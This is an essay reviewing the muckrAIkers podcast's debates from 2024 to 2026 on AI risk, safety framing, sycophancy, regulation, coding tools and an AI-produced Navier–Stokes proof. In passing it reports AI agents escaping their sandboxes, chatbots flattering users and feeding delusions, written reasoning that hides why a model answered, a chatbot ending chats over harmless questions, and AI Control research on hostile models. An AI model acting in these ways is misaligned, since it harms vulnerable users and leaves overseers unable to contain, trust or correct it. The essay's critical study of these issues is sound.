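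Knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. In a trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks of hands-on laboratory work. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

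The null results of 2024 no longer support much confidence. Models have made the necessary knowledge easier to acquire, though lack of manual skill was still a serious obstacle in the most recent test on this scale. This threat model is incomplete, but it is far from a Pascal's mugging.

It also makes the open release of models harder to defend. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away. CFG's *We have no Science of safe AI* notes that current methods often suppress dangerous capabilities without eliminating them.

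But open models also let outsiders study a system without its owner's permission, and they spread power more widely. Elizabeth Seger, who led the report *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, spoke to AXRP (2023), a podcast on existential risk from AI, about what democratising AI would mean. Anyone who shares Krawczuk's worry about concentrated power faces a dilemma, because the safest policy on biological risk leaves the most capable models in the hands of a few companies.

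A technical compromise may be possible. In the Into AI Safety episode *Pretraining Safety w/ Ethan Roland*, Haimes interviews a researcher working on gradient routing, a training method that steers dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the network. A developer could then remove that part before publishing the rest, or unlock it only for users whose identity it had verified. The leading companies would still have to adopt the method.

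### Intelligence and heredity

Two chapters of the 2024 interview are about eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. The reading list includes *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that people who rank humans by a single inherited quantity called intelligence find it natural to imagine a machine at the top of the ranking. Haimes also singles out François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills.

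This criticism gives good reason to distrust loose talk of a machine "a thousand times smarter" than a person, but it is a weaker argument about danger. An AI system that can find security flaws and deceive its operators is a hazard whether or not its abilities form a single quantity, and worrying about it doesn't require any belief about heredity in humans. The history of an idea also doesn't show whether it is true.

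### The word "safety"

In 2025 Krawczuk and Haimes turned from the AI safety community's beliefs to how companies use its vocabulary. muckrAIkers' *The Co-opting of Safety* opens with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. For 16 hours on 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, as 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* recounts. The hosts contrast the AI industry with ordinary safety engineering, where the builder of a bridge or an aircraft must state its purpose and the conditions in which it will work.

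Much of the episode is about underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues, whose paper is in the show notes, trained models that scored equally well on the usual tests but behaved differently from one another under new conditions. In some cases the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A good test score therefore can't show that a system is safe for a use nobody specified, and a general chatbot has no specified use.

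The hosts also attack the "alignment tax", the idea that a company gives up performance when it makes a model safer. One of their sources is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), which found that alignment training improved large models on many standard tests. If so, the company gets a better product and can describe the work as a public service. Krawczuk adds that some of the work is tax-deductible.

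They have support from both sides of the old dispute. *Safetywashing* (2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, found that scores on several popular safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can report progress on safety just by building a stronger model. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on safety-critical systems such as nuclear plants, argues in Computer Says Kill's *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf* that the industry is reducing an established discipline to sham benchmarks.

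But a technique that helps the company can also help the user. A model that follows instructions reliably is more profitable and less likely to delete somebody's files. The charge of co-option is most convincing where the company's and the user's interests diverge, as they do in the next episode.

### Chatbots that seem like persons

In *AI Safety for Who?*, Krawczuk says that without AI safety there would be no wave of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, and none of the mental health tragedies that followed.

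In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of a chatbot's answers they prefer, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

Krawczuk argues that if developers believe a model has values, they can check them only by seeing whether it behaves as a decent person would, so they train it to act like a person, and people respond to it as one. He counts instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples to answer requests, as part of this training. He says that a raw language model only continues a text and never presents itself as somebody, which constantly reminds users that they are dealing with a machine. He would like interfaces to show the alternative words the model might have chosen, or even a roulette wheel.

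Haimes agreed that companies exploit people's social instincts, but he put more blame on the chat window, which looks like a conversation with a friend. He also objected to the word "cause", because psychotic episodes have many causes, including genes and upbringing, and suggested "triggering risk factor" instead. Krawczuk accepted this but defended the narrower claim that without the model, that person would probably not have had that episode at that time.

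The link between approval and flattery is the best-supported part. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so a model trained on their choices learns to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which weakened another training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

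There is also evidence against treating alignment as the root of the problem. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large models repeated users' opinions back to them even before any RLHF. Krawczuk himself mentions ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that turned people's statements into questions and persuaded some of them that it understood, although nobody had aligned it. Companies sell artificial friends through apps such as Replika because customers want them, and would do so even if the AI safety community had never existed.

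Not all safety research depends on machines being humanlike, either. *AI Control* (2024), which is in the notes to both the 2024 interview and *The Co-opting of Safety*, assumes that a model may be hostile and examines how its operators can use it anyway. Davidad even sees the humanlike character as a protection. He told The Cognitive Revolution that models absorb a sense of good and evil from human writing, that training on written principles strengthens the good side, and that the market now rewards alignment because misaligned products don't sell. But many users liked the flattering ChatGPT, which weakens his claim about the market.

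It is harder to establish how many people are harmed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. These figures don't show how many of those people ChatGPT made worse. Individual cases give more direct evidence. Haimes later interviewed Allan Brooks of the Human Line Project for Into AI Safety. Over three weeks of conversation in 2025, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics.

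Results from controlled studies are more mixed. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it most were lonelier and more dependent at the end, though lonely people may also seek out chatbots. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested the chatbot Therabot on 210 adults, and its users' depression eased much more than that of people on a waiting list. Therabot also converses like a person, but its developers designed it only for therapy, and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger.

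That result contradicts Krawczuk's statement that a believable artificial person will cause harm "just by existing". It fits his complaint about "everything machines" much better. Haimes pointed out that Anthropic's terms of September 2025 excluded therapy but allowed "wellness", and that users can't be expected to diagnose themselves to know which one they need. In *AI + Democracy*, Siddarth describes research across 70 countries in which 43% of people would use AI for emotional support.

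The hosts thought companies had put their effort in the wrong place. Krawczuk cited *The Banal Evil of AI Safety*, an essay by the machine learning researcher Ben Recht, to argue that a harmless question about proteins could make Claude end a conversation while talk of suicide did not. Haimes pointed out that Anthropic had just added such a feature. He also thought that ending the chat was a poor response, because the user can open another, and that a fixed message should help the person reach care.

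### Rules borrowed from driverless cars

Krawczuk bases his proposed remedy on the rules for testing driverless cars. As he describes them, a company applies for a permit and defines an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to work. It has to explain why it believes the car is safe in those conditions, supply evidence and report failures. If the explanation is wrong, the company is liable. A chatbot sold for emotional support would likewise have to meet the standards for mental health software, and its maker would be held responsible for deaths.

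Haimes thought the example made the regulators look too good. Tesla sold a system called "Full Self-Driving" that legally counted as driver assistance, and so avoided the testing rules. An AI company could do the same by calling therapy "wellness". Krawczuk replied that the rules had at least kept Tesla from testing driverless cars in California, where it would have had to publish its failures.

Waymo's record fits his example fairly well. The company went through the permit process, and it reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. California also attaches conditions to its permits, so the regulator can restrict where a company's cars drive without banning them.

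Chatbots are harder to divide this way, since one model may help with both homework and a mental health crisis. Legislators have started with companion chatbots, the clearest category. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer them to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

A permit would also change the position of outside examiners. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the host says auditors have told him for years that their first priority is to be invited back. His guest, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, is more hopeful, because users soon expose a model whose published honesty scores are false. Users can expose a fault that millions of them see within two days, but a chatbot that slowly feeds one person's delusion in private may never be noticed. An examiner with a legal right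 to the company's records would have a better chance of finding it.

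## Hype, company incentives and a change of mind, 2024 to 2026

Without a right to see AI companies' records, outsiders have to judge the companies by their publications, press reports and economists' work. Haimes and Krawczuk often discuss such sources on muckrAIkers. In October 2024 they asked why anybody would invest in OpenAI, which was set to lose $5 billion that year. They predicted a "winter" for the company, and over the following months they examined the claims that kept investors interested.

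### Scaling, system cards and productivity

muckrAIkers' *The End of Scaling?* came out that November, after The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that the leading companies were gaining less from training larger models on more data. The hosts used the reports to compare what AI had promised with what it had delivered. They also brought in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, a paper on quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs more cheaply. The paper found that this rounding does more damage the more data a model has learned from, so a second way of saving money also seemed to be reaching its limit.

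They cited the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.7% in total over ten years. They also cited *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, in which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiply the probabilities of ten necessary events to get 0.4%. That method is very sensitive to small misjudgements. Ten events have a joint probability of 0.6% if each is given 60%, but 11% if each is given 80%.

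The press reports were roughly right about basic training but a poor guide to overall progress. A year later, Krawczuk mentioned a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale run of basic training since GPT-4o in 2024 and had instead trained existing models further. The models kept improving anyway. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a 2026 model, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

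In December 2024 the hosts discussed o1, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI published it with a "system card", a document about how the company had tested the model and what risks it had found. Such cards grew out of an effort to make AI more transparent, and Haimes and Krawczuk argued that OpenAI had turned the idea into a "marketing gimmick". They read the card adversarially because they thought nobody could get much meaning out of it otherwise.

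Their sources partly support this suspicion. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always (A). Models then picked (A) more often on new questions and gave reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern, so a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it did something. The hosts also discussed how many attempts a score allows. A model that solves a problem one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret the result.

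Later events mostly supported the hosts. They had discussed o1's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in February 2026 OpenAI said the test was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The charge that the card was marketing is less fair for the parts that drew on tests by two outside groups, Apollo Research and METR.

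In muckrAIkers' *Breaking Down the Economics of AI* (2025), the hosts sorted the industry's economic promises into three clusters: automating expensive work such as programming, removing costs such as call centres and corporate art, and making the whole economy grow explosively. Their best evidence came from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 workers with employment records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, and any average effect on pay or hours was smaller than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, though, so they measured the effects of much weaker tools.

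The hosts also cited Klarna, a payments company that planned to hire people again after relying on AI. Customer service has since shrunk slightly, but its cost is far from eliminated. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Explosive growth usually means at least 30% a year, which doubles an economy in under three years. The argument for it assumes AI that can replace nearly all human labour, so a few years of ordinary growth don't refute it.

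On programming, the hosts had asked, as many sceptics did, to see useful changes that AI had contributed to public software projects. Krawczuk revised his own view of this before the end of the year.

### The unlabelled data file

On 14 December 2025 Krawczuk opened a recording by joking that he had become an AI booster. Haimes published the recording on 12 January 2026 as muckrAIkers' *AI Skeptic PWNED by Facts and Logic*. Krawczuk wanted to make his change of mind public because he thinks critics lose credibility when they attack a weak version of the other side. For instance, pointing to a puzzle that a chatbot can't solve doesn't explain why so many people find chatbots useful.

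Krawczuk used to object that AI coding saved no time overall. A programmer who asks for a whole program gets it quickly, but then has to fit it into other software and correct its errors without a mental picture of how it works. He and Haimes had discussed supporting research, including the Danish study. He thought of the tools as a casino, where people enjoy the occasional win and don't add up the hours they lost.

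He also had a theoretical reason for doubt. Every further step in a task or extra piece of context gave the model another chance to go wrong, and nothing inside it checked whether the whole still made sense. He said people have such a check and strengthen it with notation and tools.

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the task, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 0.999 about 90%. A small gain in reliability therefore makes much longer tasks feasible. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

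But the formula assumes nobody catches a mistake. If tests find nine errors out of ten in time for the model to fix them, a reliability of 99% per step is effectively 99.9%. Software comes with many such tests, which made programming a likely place for the argument to fail first.

It failed for Krawczuk at work. He and his colleagues had a file of instrument readings with no column headings, and only the file's name hinted at the contents. They gave the file to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running the new model Opus 4.5, and asked what it could make of the data. On the first attempt, it produced a very reasonable viewer for that type of data.

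Krawczuk checked afterwards and found that people had discussed such data online and built similar viewers, so he called the result a feat of recall. Still, he hadn't expected recall to get this far with the money available. He could now build systems that tolerated the model's mistakes and gave good results almost every time, without supervising each step or spending a lot. One file is a small sample, and he said his expertise in the task helped.

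Haimes said that he had already held roughly this view. He thought the tool still needed careful preparation, but that Anthropic had done it for the user with special tools and extra training data. Krawczuk agreed, and listed file indexing, prompts, plug-ins and subordinate agents among the things Anthropic's engineers had tuned together after billions of dollars of investment. He said the companies had instead promised that general usefulness would come from training ever larger models.

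Haimes also worried about what programmers stop learning. People who build a program from the ground up find out where it can fail, but those who receive a finished one may never notice a case it doesn't cover. If the result matters, somebody has to check it, which again makes the time savings doubtful. This objection is strong for software that runs a hospital or a bank, but much weaker for a viewer that one team uses to look at its own data.

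### Rote tasks

Krawczuk's explanation of what had changed depends on the idea of a rote task. Its details may differ every time, but it stays close to a familiar pattern, and you can "safely turn your brain off" once it has begun. Work is not rote if someone has to watch what is happening and adjust.

His example is a content management system, the software behind a blog or news site. The programmer gets a list of the things it must store, such as pages, comments, users and images, and writes functions to create, read, update and delete each one. This takes technical knowledge, but there is a standard way to do it, which will work if there are no special requirements such as very high speed.

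Talking to the customer and drawing up the list is different, because most customers want similar things but one will have a small requirement that the standard list doesn't cover. A company could make even this part rote by accepting only customers who fit its existing categories. Krawczuk therefore suggested predicting what AI will do next by looking for tasks from which people can remove high-stakes decisions made on the spot. He expected that all programmers would have to work like a senior engineer in charge of interns, writing specifications and checking results.

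Krawczuk's view of the companies' prospects changed only a little. He had thought OpenAI and Anthropic could never earn back what they spent. Now he gave all the main competitors some chance of surviving a restructuring, if they raised enough cash or went public early enough. He thought they would end up making specialised and very powerful tools for software and data. Haimes remained more doubtful, and pointed out that the internet was a great technology and still had a bubble.

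Krawczuk expected a crash too. He thought no company would win the whole market, since Google had caught up and the French company Mistral sold a cheaper product that people liked. Users had also reacted angrily to signs that ChatGPT would carry advertisements. He gave no date for the crash, so his forecast is hard to test. Anthropic has since taken the route he described, at least as far as filing for a public share offering, and it amended that filing in November 2026.

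Krawczuk didn't revise his opinion of AGI. A broken program usually has a cause that an engineer can find, and a company can run tests automatically and train the next model on the results. Work in a physical laboratory is much less orderly. Robots may learn partly from videos of people, but he considers that a separate effort with separate machinery, so he doesn't see it as evidence of a general intelligence.

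Both hosts also thought the social harms were unchanged. A better coding tool doesn't help illustrators who have lost the jobs that paid their bills, and data centres still need the energy. Krawczuk added that usefulness does affect the decisions of buyers who don't bear these harms. He thought copyright might be one way to make the companies pay. A German court had found that OpenAI's models stored song lyrics, and if other courts followed, rights holders in Europe could demand licences.

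### Boosters and loose leashes

By April 2026 the hosts were more interested in who was promoting AI and why. muckrAIkers' *The AI Booster Tier List* (2026) ranks boosters from A to F, mainly by how much they depend on AI's reputation and how much power they have over others. Genuine enthusiasts rank highest, such as a plumber who has automated his data entry and admits, when asked, that the technology has drawbacks. Denial-prone boosters use the same tools but reject the criticism. People whose careers benefit from the attention AI receives come next. Krawczuk and Haimes (2026) put safety researchers in this group and conceded that they arguably belong there themselves, though Krawczuk said they were "completely failing at the grift".

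Corporate boosters can impose AI on other people, such as by using it to justify layoffs. Below them are people who sell products built on AI, and at the bottom are the heads of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, whose position depends entirely on AI. The hosts partly exempted Google because it would still earn money from advertising if the bubble burst.

The ranking is meant to help critics choose their tactics. Krawczuk advised assuming good faith in most people, sticking to claims one can back up, and finding out what a defensive person is afraid of, such as losing a job shortly before retirement. For business people, he suggested that AI companies could fund a pool similar to one in Germany, where buyers of USB sticks and printers pay a small fee that goes to copyright holders. Haimes doubted that any single conversation would convince the heads of the AI companies, and Krawczuk thought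 mockery or public debunking might work better on people so closely tied to the industry.

They also returned to "crit-hype", in which critics unintentionally advertise a product by calling it dangerous. On the day of the recording, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable for general release. Krawczuk believed that the individuals involved were sincere, but that the company was copying an old OpenAI tactic for getting attention. But the warning had substance, since that same month the model became the first to beat a small test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

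That summer, AI agents at several organisations escaped their test environments, or sandboxes. A Lawfare podcast discussed the incidents and the independent reviews that followed. In *Sandboxes Are Optional Now, Apparently*, muckrAIkers described the agents as slipping "their (very loose) leashes", which puts much of the blame on the developers. But weak containment only matters if agents can exploit it, and they had become much better at doing so.

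In *Bored in the AGI Era*, Haimes explained why he had stopped paying attention to new models. Krawczuk disagreed, arguing that it was still worth tracking where the industry's story diverges from the evidence.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and Epoch AI's test

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a well-behaved flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. The agents proved that it can in three dimensions.

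About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computation cost several million dollars.

The agents built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had worked out how to combine an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one with a singularity. In the mathematicians' construction, the outside force on the fluid became irregular, but the prize problem requires it to stay smooth. The agents found a way to keep it smooth.

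It is hard to call this task rote, because no standard method existed for the missing step and experts who knew the strategy well had not managed it. Krawczuk could answer that a large enough team of agents can break a search into small, routine parts. But by that standard most mathematical research would be rote, and the term would be little help in predicting what AI can't do.

The proof also counts against the multiplying-errors argument. If all five million messages had needed to be correct, the chance of success would have been below 1% even with an error rate of one in a million. The agents must have been able to recover from mistakes.

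There is also a dispute over credit, which does not affect whether the proof is correct. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved related problems with the help of several companies' models, including OpenAI's. In a statement about his contacts with OpenAI, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that its researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI said, in a passage Willison quotes on his blog, that it started on 1 September because of a rumour and had not seen the work. It acknowledged that the pair came first on the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that the quarrel raises the question of whether scientists can safely use a company's tools for unpublished discoveries.

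Mathematicians disagreed about what they had gained from the solution. Some told Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that it taught them little. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, was more concerned about colleagues who still called AI overhyped, a position he expected to look "hopelessly naïve" before long. In *Pulling the Ladder Up on Math*, Krawczuk set out to explain to people whose first reaction was "so what?" why the mathematicians' complaints matter. A correct proof can still leave the field with less understanding than a slower human proof would have, and Haimes had feared a similar loss for programmers.

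Two months after the proof, the research group Epoch AI published a test that fits Krawczuk's account much better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but their work was still useful. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings, which is much like finding out what a customer needs.

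The contrast with the proof suggests that Krawczuk was slightly wrong about which tasks AI can take over. He said in December 2025 that a task only has to be rote, not verifiable. The Navier–Stokes problem was far from rote, but it was stated exactly and a computer could confirm the answer. Epoch's research tasks had no such check, and the models couldn't provide one because they rated their own output above better work by people.
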